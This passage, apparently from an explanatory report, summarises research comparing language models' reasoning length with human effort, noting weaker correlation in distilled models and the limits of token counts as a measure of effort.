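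How a model learned to reason also seems to affect how closely its effort matches people's. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) reports that the correlation with human effort fell from 0.64 to 0.34 in distilled models, which learn from another model's output. A model may therefore learn to write reasoning without learning to adjust the length of that reasoning to the problem as people do. In the paper's own experiments, changing the reasoning budget of two GPT-OSS models did not change how closely their effort matched people's.

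Token counts are a rough measure of a model's effort, because one token may require more of the network's layers than another. Human response times are also rough, but they include the steps people take silently, whereas a token count leaves out everything a model computes within a forward pass.
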